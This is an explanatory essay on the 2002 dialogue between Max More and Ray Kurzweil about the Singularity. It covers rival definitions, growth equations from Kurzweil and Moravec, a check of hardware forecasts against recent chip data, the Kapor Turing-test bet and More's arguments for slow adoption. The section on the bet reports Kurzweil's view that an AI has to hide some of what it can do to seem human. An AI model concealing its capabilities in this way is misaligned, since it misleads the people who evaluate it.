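# Max More and Ray Kurzweil's 2002 Dialogue on the Singularity: Gradual Surge or Sharp Break

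## The dialogue, its authors and three meanings of "Singularity"

On 26 February 2002 the website KurzweilAI.net published *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a written dialogue between a philosopher and an inventor about how fast technology might take people beyond their present biological limits. Writers on the future use "Singularity" to mean a transition in which intelligence greater than human transforms civilisation. More and Kurzweil both expected one during the twenty-first century. They argued about how much economic habits, organisations and human psychology would delay it, and whether anyone could predict when it would happen.

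Max More studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. The Observer (1995) reported in a cover story that, while still a student, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles and took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California in 1995, according to FreedomFest's *Max More* (2022), a conference biography. There he and a friend, Tom Morrow, developed a philosophy around "extropy", a word Morrow coined for the opposite of entropy, meaning intelligence, vitality and growth. By 2002 More was president of the Extropy Institute, a non-profit organisation that ran conferences and a public email list, the Extropians list. The institute also had a magazine dating from 1988, and five days before the dialogue came out,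 More (2002) announced in *EXTROPY* that the magazine was relaunching on the web. He also advised businesses on coping with change, and much of what he says in the dialogue about delay comes from watching companies struggle with new software.

Ray Kurzweil came from engineering. *Kurzweil, Ray*, a profile on the management writer Tom Peters's website, lists him as the founder of nine businesses and the principal developer of, among other things, the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition software. KurzweilAI.net was his own site, devoted to artificial intelligence and the future, so he was both More's host and his opponent. He was also writing a book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

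More and Kurzweil were only mild opponents. Eight months before the dialogue, Kurzweil had given the keynote at the Extropy Institute's EXTRO-5 conference in San Jose, a talk called *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2001), like his book. More gave the opening address, according to the programme in the Extropy Institute's *Support our future*. In the dialogue, More names Kurzweil among the thinkers who shaped his views. They agree that superhuman intelligence is possible and desirable, and don't debate either point. This lets them get to details quickly, but it also means that the text contains no real sceptic.

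Both used the vocabulary of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use science and technology to move beyond human limits. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* defines posthumans as those who have overcome the biological, neurological and psychological constraints that evolution built into humans. They would not age, for example, and could reshape their own bodies and emotions. A "transhuman" is someone in the process of becoming posthuman. In a lexicon posted to the Extropians list two months before the dialogue, More (2001) defined a transhuman as a person actively preparing to become posthuman. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a separate document for the World Transhumanist Association, used the word for an intermediate form between human and posthuman. In the dialogue, More uses "transhuman transition" in something close to Bostrom's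 sense, to mean a stage that the species passes through.

The text begins as an interview. Kurzweil asks four short questions (what led More to the subject, how he defines the Singularity, whether he expects one, and when), and More answers each. Kurzweil then replies at length, bringing in equations and an old email exchange with the roboticist Hans Moravec. More sets out his doubts, Kurzweil answers those too, and the two close with thanks. More therefore got to define the terms, and Kurzweil had the last word on nearly everything of substance. The Extropy Institute's FAQ lists the exchange as a "debate" from 2003, but it dates from 2002.

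### Vinge's idea

More started from the ideas of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent by itself. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. A person might become so closely linked to a computer that the person counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

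However the first greater-than-human intelligence arose, Vinge expected that it could work on creating a still greater one, which would arrive sooner, and so on. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge also drew a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought the coming change would be a jump of that size and might be quick. He wrote that "we will be in the Posthuman era" a month or two after the first superhuman intelligence, or perhaps a day or two after it.

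Vinge's usage combines several claims. One concerns speed, and another concerns superhuman minds, which he considered the essence of the Singularity. A third concerns what anyone can know in advance. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. A person could accept one of these claims and reject the others. More told Kurzweil that Vinge's usage left the exact definition open, and he offered three possible definitions.

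### Wall, AI-Singularity and surge

More first defines the Singularity as a "wall" or "prediction horizon" beyond which people today can say nothing useful about the future. He noticed that this definition combines two ideas. Some people put the wall at a fixed date, often around 2035, when they expect artificial intelligence and nanotechnology (machinery built with atomic precision) to be in full force. They usually fix a date because they believe superintelligence will arrive in one instantaneous break with the past. But the horizon could also move. As change speeds up, people can see fewer years ahead, but the horizon still recedes as they advance, much as a driver in thickening fog sees less of the road but never reaches the edge of what he can see. No particular year is special on this second reading, and neither reading implies a particular outcome for humans.

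In his December 2001 lexicon, More had defined the Singularity only in this way, as a "point or short period" beyond which nothing can reliably be conceived. So the division into three meanings may have been fairly new to him when Kurzweil asked.

The second definition is the AI-Singularity, which More also called Moravec's Singularity because it came closest to that roboticist's detailed vision. It is the fastest and most abrupt of the three, and it depends entirely on the assumption that superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI. The machines rapidly surpass humans because they do not carry the "legacy hardware" of a human body and brain, and humans have no guaranteed place in what comes next. In the happier versions, the machines choose to raise humans to their own level by uploading them, which means transferring each personality from the brain to a computer, but even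 then humans do not control what happens.

More believed in the third meaning, the Singularity as a surge. In this view, progress keeps accelerating, perhaps less steeply than some projections suggest, and transforms the human condition "rapidly but not discontinuously". The rate of change need not approach infinity. More gave two reasons for still calling this a Singularity. The passage from human to posthuman would be very brief by historical standards, even if it took decades, and the posthuman condition would probably be largely incomprehensible to today's humans. The second reason retains part of the idea of the Singularity as a wall, and More said explicitly that the surge is compatible with a moving horizon.

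The surge differs most from the AI-Singularity in what happens to people, who become posthuman in stages, some further along than others. Max More thought it fairly likely that very long lives would come before superintelligence. He also denied that any of this was inevitable, because a biological war could end the process or a culture could turn against it.

### Why More did not expect a single runaway machine

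More granted that superintelligence might arrive as a single runaway AI. His "tentative assessment" was that two of Vinge's other routes were more likely: networks of computers and users becoming a distributed superintelligence, and interfaces that join people ever more closely to their machines. He expected biology to add to human intelligence as well, at least early on. He thought computers as powerful as the brain were likely by about 2030, but he remained "to be convinced that this will immediately lead to superhuman intelligence". If that step takes time, other developments can happen in the meantime, including improvements to people. He also worried that predicting a sudden Singularity on a particular date invites people to wait for rescue.

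More did not argue in any detail for the network and interface routes to superintelligence, and Vinge makes the better case for them. Vinge wrote that improving human intelligence should be easier than building a mind from nothing, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He also expected the software for a thinking machine to need many false starts, so such machines would appear only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. More kept the routes that run through people and dropped Vinge's blink-of-an-eye speed. But Vinge held that enhanced humans and networks could set off the same runaway as a computer, so a human route does not by itself make the final stretch slow. More needed his separate argument about economic and psychological delay to show that it would be slow.

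### Kurzweil's surge

Kurzweil replied that the laws of technological evolution, as he understood them, imply "at least" a surge in More's sense during the first half of the century. The dialogue therefore doesn't support a simple contrast between More as a gradualist and Kurzweil as a believer in a sudden break. Kurzweil called his main growth model "the conservative view of the Singularity". He wrote that exponential growth starts slowly and then becomes explosive, but the rate never becomes literally infinite, though it may look that way to somebody who cannot keep up. He also showed that slightly different equations give an infinite result at a definite date, but he found that outcome hard to imagine and assumed that the formulas stop just short of it.

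More and Kurzweil used "wall" in slightly different senses. Kurzweil took a wall to imply infinite change, like the event horizon of a black hole, while More required only change too fast and deep for human minds to comprehend, which a finite surge could produce. Kurzweil answered that people would enhance themselves as they went, so at any moment the changes would make sense to someone, though that someone might be a superintelligence.

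More and Kurzweil also differed on the order of events. Kurzweil expected nonbiological intelligence to match human intelligence and very quickly exceed it before 2030. The two kinds of mind would then grow more intimate for a "relatively brief" period before the nonbiological kind dwarfed unenhanced humans. More thought superintelligence would likely come from enhanced people and their networks, so in his version the merging starts earlier and contributes more to the result. He considered a strong AI arriving by itself, ahead of the enhanced humans, only an outside possibility. Both versions end with humans and machines combined, and in *The Singularity*, a piece for the website Edge, Kurzweil described the next stage as amplifying "our own intellectual powers with the results of our technology".

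### The dates

| | Max More | Ray Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | Hardware equal to a brain by about 2030; no date for superhuman intelligence | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 |
| Singularity, central date | Around the middle of the century | Around 2045 |
| Singularity, range | Not before 2020, probably not after 2100 | At least a surge in the first half of the century |

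A machine passes the Turing test if it can be mistaken for a human in conversation. Kurzweil had just publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would do this by 2029.

For part of the dialogue, More thought their forecasts were much further apart than they were. He took Kurzweil's conservative view to mean superhuman intelligence and a posthuman transition by 2030, joked that this made More the "ultra-conservative", and wondered whether the remaining human future was 25 years or 50 or more. He thought someone with 50 years ahead should save heavily, while someone with 25 might reasonably spend almost everything. Kurzweil corrected him, saying that passing the Turing test would be a milestone but would not immediately change human identity, and that the other technologies would need longer to mature. Kurzweil put the Singularity at 2045 and More's best guess was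 around mid-century, so Kurzweil reckoned that they were "about five years apart". More's mistake is easy to understand, because Kurzweil had seemed to allow little time between the first strong AI and what followed.

More's and Kurzweil's central guesses were five years apart, but the two men differed much more in their confidence than in their dates. More gave a range 80 years wide and said that he could not answer the question with any precision. Kurzweil gave a single year, or close to it, and believed he had the data to support it.

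### "Posthuman" or "post-biological"

Kurzweil had another objection to More's phrase about the "remaining human future". He preferred to call the period after the Singularity "post biological", because the new intelligence would derive from human designs and from study of the human brain, and could properly count as still human. He also thought that much of the opposition to these technologies came from the belief that people were about to lose something profound, and that More's wording would encourage this belief.

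More had once made the same objection to "posthuman" that Kurzweil made in 2002. In *Re: "Post-humanism": The right term?* (1999), More told the Extropians list that he was trying out "ultrahuman" instead, because transhumanists could defend their aim as improving on humanity and adding to its best qualities, not abolishing it. He also planned to remove "posthuman" from the institute's definition of transhumanism. The replacement never caught on, and by 2002 he was using "posthuman" again.

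## Kurzweil's case: equations, trend data and dates

Kurzweil based his dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which he had put in its strongest form a year before the dialogue in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). Under this law, each stage of an evolutionary process produces better tools for the next, so the process speeds up exponentially. For example, DNA sped up biological evolution by keeping a record of what had worked, and engineers now use existing computers to design new ones. Kurzweil added a further feedback loop in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the exponential rate itself rises exponentially. He called this double exponential growth.

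He applied the law to all technology and to the whole history of life, and estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. He therefore claimed that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade brings twice as much progress as the one before, the ten decades add up to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.

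Exponential growth usually ends when some resource runs out, and Kurzweil agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. He expected Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he thought a new technology would take over each time an old one levelled off, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth such technology in computing and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

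His best evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. The evidence for accelerating progress in general is much weaker. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) describes how Theodore Modis collected a list of evolutionary turning points and fitted an S-curve to them, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same list and found a rate of change that doubled every decade, so the list is weak evidence for either view. Sandberg also reviews work by the economist Robin Hanson, who modeled two million years of world output as three periods of growth, in which output doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The growth rate rose sharply between periods but was roughly steady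 within each one, including the industrial era.

### From knowledge to a double exponential

The equations that Kurzweil showed More concern computing alone. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

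V = a·W

dW/dt = b·V

Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = ab·W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to how much already exists. The solution is an ordinary exponential, W = W₀·e^(ab·t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge therefore doubles at a fixed interval, for example every three years.

Kurzweil's data didn't behave like that, because the doubling time kept shrinking. So he added spending on computation, N, and assumed that it grows at its own exponential rate g. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N·V, the total amount of computing that people buy. Writing k for the combined constants:

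dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W

W = W₀·exp[(k/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. But the formula Kurzweil printed in the dialogue has the form (C^(at))^(bt), which equals C^(ab·t²) because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. Its exponent grows like 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, whereas in a double exponential it would grow like 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Both curves grow faster than an ordinary exponential, but the printed one falls further and further behind the one that his starting equation yields. Sandberg reduced the printed formula to exp(Ct²) and still called it a double exponential. The slip doesn't affect Kurzweil's dates, because he took those from a separate curve fitted to data, which does have the double exponential form.

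Sandberg's more important complaint was that Kurzweil had spending grow at a fixed rate, regardless of how much knowledge grew. But a world that knows more is presumably richer, and can spend more on computers. Sandberg pointed out that if spending rises with knowledge, the equations can reach infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

### Moravec's objection

Hans Moravec had already pushed Kurzweil in that direction in their emails of February 1999. He thought V = a·W was too pessimistic, because the gains from independent innovations multiply. If one person finds an algorithm that halves the work and another a chip layout that doubles the speed, the combined gain is a factor of four. In Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), computing power therefore grows exponentially with knowledge, V = e^W. If computers also produce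 all the new knowledge, so that dW/dt = V, the solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises towards zero. Computing power is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1, 1,000 at t = −0.001, and infinite at t = 0.

Moravec soon decided that this was too optimistic. New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through a growing pile of it takes computing power too. He and Kurzweil agreed that the truth lay between their two assumptions, and then looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce infinity. Moravec tried letting the power of each computer grow in line with knowledge, as Kurzweil had, and letting the number of computers grow the same way. Total computing power is then V = W². With a steady contribution from human researchers, which he set at 1, the equation becomes:

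dW/dt = W² + 1

W = tan(t)

The tangent goes to infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57 in the model's units of time. Each of the two assumptions behind this result looks modest, and Moravec was surprised that together they produced a singularity.

A general version shows how little it takes. Suppose that dW/dt = W^p and that W starts at 1. For any p above 1, the solution is:

W = [1 − (p − 1)·t]^(−1/(p − 1))

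The bracket shrinks to zero, and W goes to infinity, at t = 1/(p − 1). This happens at t = 1 when p = 2, at t = 10 when p = 1.1, and at t = 100 when p = 1.01. When p = 1, W grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, derived this result with the exponent written as (n + 1)/n, which puts the singularity at t = n. This is why Kurzweil told More that "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" separates the wall from the surge. Nobody could measure the growth of world knowledge well enough to tell p = 1 from p = 1.01.

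The exponent could also be below 1. Hal Finney raised this possibility on the Extropians list in November 1999, arguing that diminishing returns would set in and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort. With p = 0.5, the solution is W = (1 + t/2)², which grows more slowly than any exponential. Depending on the exponent, the same family of equations can therefore produce infinite growth in finite time, exponential growth or slower growth, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which is right.

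Kurzweil had an argument for growth that stays just short of a mathematical singularity. In a later exchange with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, he suggested that the value of a network to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size. A network of n people is then worth n·log n in total, well below the n² given by a popular rule of thumb. One of Moravec's 2003 equations, dW/dt = W·(1 + log W), describes growth of this kind. Its solution, W = exp(e^t − 1), is Kurzweil's double exponential and has no singularity, but squaring the logarithm in the equation produces one. So some feedback from knowledge to spending is compatible with Kurzweil's surge, but it has to be very weak.

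His other reason was physical. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), he dismissed growth to infinity in the appendix to his 2005 book because the world seems to hold only finite matter. This is reasonable, but a real process could follow an explosive curve for a long way before physical limits stopped it, and people living through it would see something much more like a sharp break than a gradual surge.

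### The fitted curve

None of these equations contains a date. Kurzweil got his dates by fitting a curve to the twentieth-century machines and extending it:

Calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, raising 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, to the power 1.23 gives 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 16.03, so $1,000 should buy about 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second. For 2049 the exponent is 26.16, which gives about 1.4 × 10^26 calculations per second.

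Kurzweil compared these numbers with the brain. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which makes 2 × 10^16 calculations per second per brain. The human race, at ten billion brains, comes to 2 × 10^26. On his curve, $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain late in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049, and one cent buys the same amounts in 2037 and 2059. These all match the dates he gave. His arithmetic is therefore correct, which leaves the question of whether computers kept to the curve.

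Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* is a good test. The research group, which tracks trends in computing, divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It measures performance in "bit-operations" per second, which is the peak operations per second on a chip's specification sheet times the number of bits in each operation, so one 8-bit operation counts as eight. In early 2023 a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 7 × 10^13 8-bit operations per second, or half as many at 16 bits.

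| | Calculations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve for 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil's 2002 estimate for one brain | 2 × 10^16 |
| AI chips, early 2023 (8-bit operations) | 7 × 10^13 |
| AI chips, end of 2025 (8-bit operations) | 1.8 × 10^14 |

The curve was about 150 times too high for 2023. Using other hardware doesn't change that gap much. *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists 2023 chips at between 5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000. Epoch AI's figures also slightly overstate performance per dollar, since they use peak speeds and leave out the cost of the rest of the computer. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would narrow the gap, but by less than a factor of two.

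Kurzweil has a possible defence in his 2001 essay, where he wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards count the calculations in neural-network connections. He expected these to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary calculations. Without that allowance, his forecast nearly matches the measured figures. But his formula has no hundredfold jump at 2000, so it's unclear where he applied the allowance. Today's AI chips are also specialised for neural-network arithmetic, so the measured figures probably already include any such saving.

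The growth rate of computing per dollar is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than its level. On his curve, the doubling time should have fallen to about 11 months by 2023 and kept falling. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3, which is slower than the one year that Kurzweil reported for around 2000. At the measured rate, it would take until the late 2030s for $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain, as he estimated it in 2002. Computing per dollar is still growing exponentially, but without the exponential rise in the growth rate that his curve assumes.

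How much this matters depends on the brain estimate, which is very uncertain. Kurzweil told More that an error of orders of magnitude in the estimate would move his dates by only a few years. That holds on his curve, where a hundredfold increase takes about six years, but at the measured rate it takes more than eleven. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he lowered the estimate to 10^14, a capacity that $1,000 of AI chips passed between 2023 and 2025. His forecast for 2023 is therefore nearly right under the new estimate but badly wrong under the old one.

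Spending on AI chips has grown faster than their performance per dollar. The figures in Epoch AI's table add up to about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold rise, while performance per dollar rose two and a half times. Buyers probably spent more because the AI they had already built was useful. If so, this is the feedback from knowledge to spending that Sandberg thought Kurzweil had left out.

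Kurzweil kept 2045 as the year of the Singularity even though he sharply lowered his hardware forecast between the 2002 dialogue and his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the book's argument as mostly an extrapolation of hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt society. In the book, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The curve in the dialogue gives 2.8 × 10^18 for 2030, nearly 30 times more.

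### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence. His main plan for the software was to copy the brain. Scientists would scan brains in increasing detail, first by slicing frozen ones and later from inside living ones, and build a mathematical model of each region. He told More that researchers had already modelled at least two dozen of the several hundred regions, and that it was conservative to expect the work to be finished by 2029.

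Kurzweil argued that the job was manageable. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, and he estimated that it compresses to 23 million, about half of which describes the brain. A finished brain contains far more information because, as he explained on Edge, the genome specifies a partly random wiring process, and experience then strengthens some connections and removes others. So engineers would need to understand a fairly compact set of instructions and then train the system they built from it.

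With three years to go, nobody has reverse-engineered a human brain. Developers built today's most capable AI without doing so, by training large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, traces ChatGPT to "connectionist" designs of the 1950s and 1960s, which treat intelligence as the product of many simple connected units. These designs borrow a general idea from the brain, but their creators didn't model its regions one at a time.

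Kurzweil offered copying the brain as proof that at least one way to strong AI existed, and told More it was not the only one. In the 2001 essay he also described training massively parallel neural networks to understand language, which was the better forecast. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all of the world's literature. This is quite close to what happened. A language model can also be fairly described as a compact design followed by very long training, so the genome argument may have been sounder than the scanning plan he attached to it.

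Better methods have also made up for some of the missing hardware growth. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year, through cheaper hardware, better algorithms and market forces. Kurzweil's curve for 2023 has prices falling by a factor of only about two a year, but it tracks the price of calculations, not of test performance. Measured by what a dollar of AI can do, change has been faster than his curve implied.

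### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil bet Kapor that his software forecast would prove correct. In Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

The rules in Kurzweil's (2002) *A wager on the Turing test* make the test much harder than a casual chat. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with the computer and two hours with each of three humans, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The people can't have any machine enhancement, and everyone may lie about their life history. A committee with one member from each side and one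 neutral member picks the judges. The last session takes place in 2029.

Kurzweil has not accepted weak evidence for his case. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he rejected the result and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

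The bet was still open in the spring of 2026. In October 2025, forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a pass under these terms at 85%, in a question that Barnett (2020) titled *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from an AI centre at Cambridge University, notes that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Kurzweil now thinks his forecast was too timid, because an AI has to hide some of what it can do to seem human. A machine could therefore fail the test by being too quick and too well informed.

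Kurzweil hasn't changed his dates. His 2024 book keeps 2045 for the Singularity, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". In 2002 he treated the Turing test as a measure of human-level intelligence, so to him passing the test and matching human abilities were more or less the same forecast. The two forecasts now differ, because a machine can hold a convincing conversation long before it can do every human job, and the newer one is much more likely to be wrong.

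### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected to giving dates at all. His comment on Kurzweil's Edge talk, in Sawyer and McCarthy's *Ray Kurzweil* (2002), appeared on 25 March 2002, four weeks after the dialogue with More. McCarthy agreed that human-level AI would come and revolutionise society, but he thought it needed fundamental conceptual advances that nobody could schedule. He said it might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take as long as 500.

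Kurzweil answered this kind of doubt in the talk itself. He expected human-level AI to come from "thousands of little steps", each just the next generation of some company's product, and didn't think progress had to wait for great breakthroughs. Knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially, he thought, so he expected the missing concepts to follow the same kind of curve.

More than twenty years later, Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks much better than McCarthy expected anyone's to, but his reasons for it look worse. Hardware fell behind his curve, and the brain models that were supposed to supply the concepts didn't arrive in time to matter. Researchers found other methods, which improved fast enough to keep 2029 plausible. If the forecast comes true for reasons Kurzweil didn't give, that will be little evidence for his next date, 2045.

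McCarthy also denied that progress was accelerating. He thought that inventions had changed human life faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. At the start of the nineteenth century, crossing North America took an expedition, and by 1869 there was a railway. The same century brought the telegraph, anaesthesia, the germ theory of disease and electric light. He suggested imagining a month without each century's inventions, and thought that going without the nineteenth century's would be much more stressful. This comparison is informal, but it exposes a gap in Kurzweil's case. Kurzweil plotted calculations per dollar, which can double every year without people's lives changing any faster.

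## More's case: what could slow the surge, and Kurzweil's replies

More accepted most of what Kurzweil said about computers, and he called Kurzweil's trend analysis the most persuasive anyone had produced. But he thought the double exponential might describe only how fast new technologies appear, not how fast they change the economy or people's lives.

More had already argued this in 1998, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson's collection of comments by thirteen people. He questioned two of Vinge's assumptions. The first was that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence. More pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not managed to use theirs to make anyone much smarter. A mind that merely thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. The second assumption was that superintelligence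 would transform the world within days or weeks. More replied that even a vastly superior mind would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He thought computer scientists were more likely than economists to imagine an overnight transformation. At the time he presented the surge as an alternative to the Singularity, but he later described it as one kind of Singularity.

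In *Singularity Analysis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the jump to superintelligence the best objection in the discussion. He answered that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human, because it would also have a computer's speed and could rewrite its own program. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with the chess computer Deep Blue, able to wonder about a move and have a million positions checked in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky granted that More could be right, since all humans have roughly similar intelligence and this might be a level at which minds tend to get stuck. But he didn't expect an AI to stay there for more than ten years. None of this addresses More's economic argument about what a superintelligence could get done in a world of slower people. Vinge didn't answer that argument in detail either.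 He still expected a superfast transition, though he thought a slow one would be much safer and hoped for it.

### Adoption takes time

In 2002 More's main example of slow adoption was the computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, but the effect on productivity became evident only in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around them. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had also taken decades to spread. More admitted that the web had spread much faster, but he contrasted it with fuel cells, which had been invented decades earlier and were only then about to contribute much to the energy supply.

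Kurzweil replied that adoption was speeding up along with everything else. He showed More a chart in which newer inventions had taken less time to reach a quarter of the US population. He conceded that progress was slower outside information technology but thought it was still exponential, and he said fuel cells were poised for rapid growth.

He was right about information technology. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. According to CTV News, it passed a billion somewhat later than it had hoped, but this growth was still extremely fast. People already had the phones and internet connections they needed. Vinge had predicted something like this in 1998, when he wrote that new technologies would be so easy to install that people would adopt them even where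 they had invested heavily in old ones. Fuel cells, by contrast, need new factories and a new fuel supply, and still provide only a tiny share of the world's energy.

But Kurzweil's chart counts users, and the businesses in More's example already had computers and for years got little measurable benefit from them. A technology can reach a billion people in four years and still take much longer to change how much they produce. Kurzweil doesn't address that part of the delay in his reply.

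### Organisations resist change

More knew about this delay from his consulting work. He told Kurzweil about projects to install customer relationship management software, which companies use to track their dealings with customers. These projects often failed even when the software worked, because managers planned badly and didn't change their business processes or their employees' incentives to fit. He called such psychological and cultural factors "future shock absorbers".

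Kurzweil agreed that many organisations can't cope with change, but he said these would not be the ones to thrive. This is a reasonable account of who wins in the end, but it explains little about how long that takes. More has the stronger argument on timing, which was what they disagreed about. A badly run company can survive for years on existing customers and contracts, and its better rival needs time to grow. If every company finds reorganisation difficult, even the best of them will be slow. Schools, courts and government departments face much less competition, so the slow ones are less likely to be replaced.

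### Programming improves slowly

More also worried about software. Programming languages and tools had improved over the previous few decades, he said, but slowly.

Kurzweil replied that in 1985, $5,000 bought speech recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary, which needed three hours of training and couldn't recognize continuous speech. By 2002, $50 bought software that had a 100,000-word vocabulary, needed five minutes of training and recognized continuous speech. He also said that three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. He estimated that software productivity was doubling about every six years, while the price-performance of processors was doubling every year.

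The estimate fits his story about the programmers fairly well. If "a few months" means three or four, the new teams needed between a ninth and a sixteenth of the labour, which implies a doubling time of six to eight years. The speech recognition example is less helpful, because some of the improvement must have come from faster processors.

Kurzweil mostly confirmed More's premise. At his rates, processors improve 4,096-fold in twelve years while programmers become four times as productive. Vinge, replying to More in 1998, had imagined an even worse case, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the best that software can do rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power then adds the same amount, so exponential progress in chips produces only linear progress in what they can do.

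Vinge left open whether the rule was true, but he suggested a way to tell. If people kept engineering large systems deterministically, he would bet on the rule. If they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology, he thought the Singularity was likely. Developers have since turned to training large neural networks instead of writing out every step. By Vinge's test, this counts against More's worry. It also means that cheap computing has replaced some of the work programmers would otherwise have done by hand.

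### Do the slower parts hold back the faster?

More's most general argument was that technology and humanity would advance at different rates in different areas, and that the slower areas would hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil accepted that the rates differ but denied that this slows anything down. He said that some people still plough with oxen, and that this has not appreciably slowed Intel's work on microprocessors.

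The example is true, but it works only because Intel needs nothing from farmers who plough with oxen. Intel needs electricity, specialised machinery, trained engineers and customers, and a serious delay in any of these would slow it down. So it matters whether the slow part supplies something the fast part needs, and whether the fast part can get it some other way.

Kurzweil had a better example in stem cells. He compared cultural and religious resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He opposed a ban on therapeutic cloning, but thought the controversy had sped up work on turning one type of cell directly into another, without eggs or fetal tissue. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka and his colleague Kazutoshi Takahashi turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, an alternative route close to the one Kurzweil had expected.

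Kurzweil argued that even two world wars and the Great Depression had not slowed the long-term trends. More didn't really dispute this. He thought a cultural revolt was unlikely to stop progress worldwide but very likely to stop it in some places, giving the example of a woman who dies in childbirth because her culture refuses her medical attention. Kurzweil strongly agreed. Local resistance of this kind can keep people from living to see a Singularity, even if it barely affects the date.

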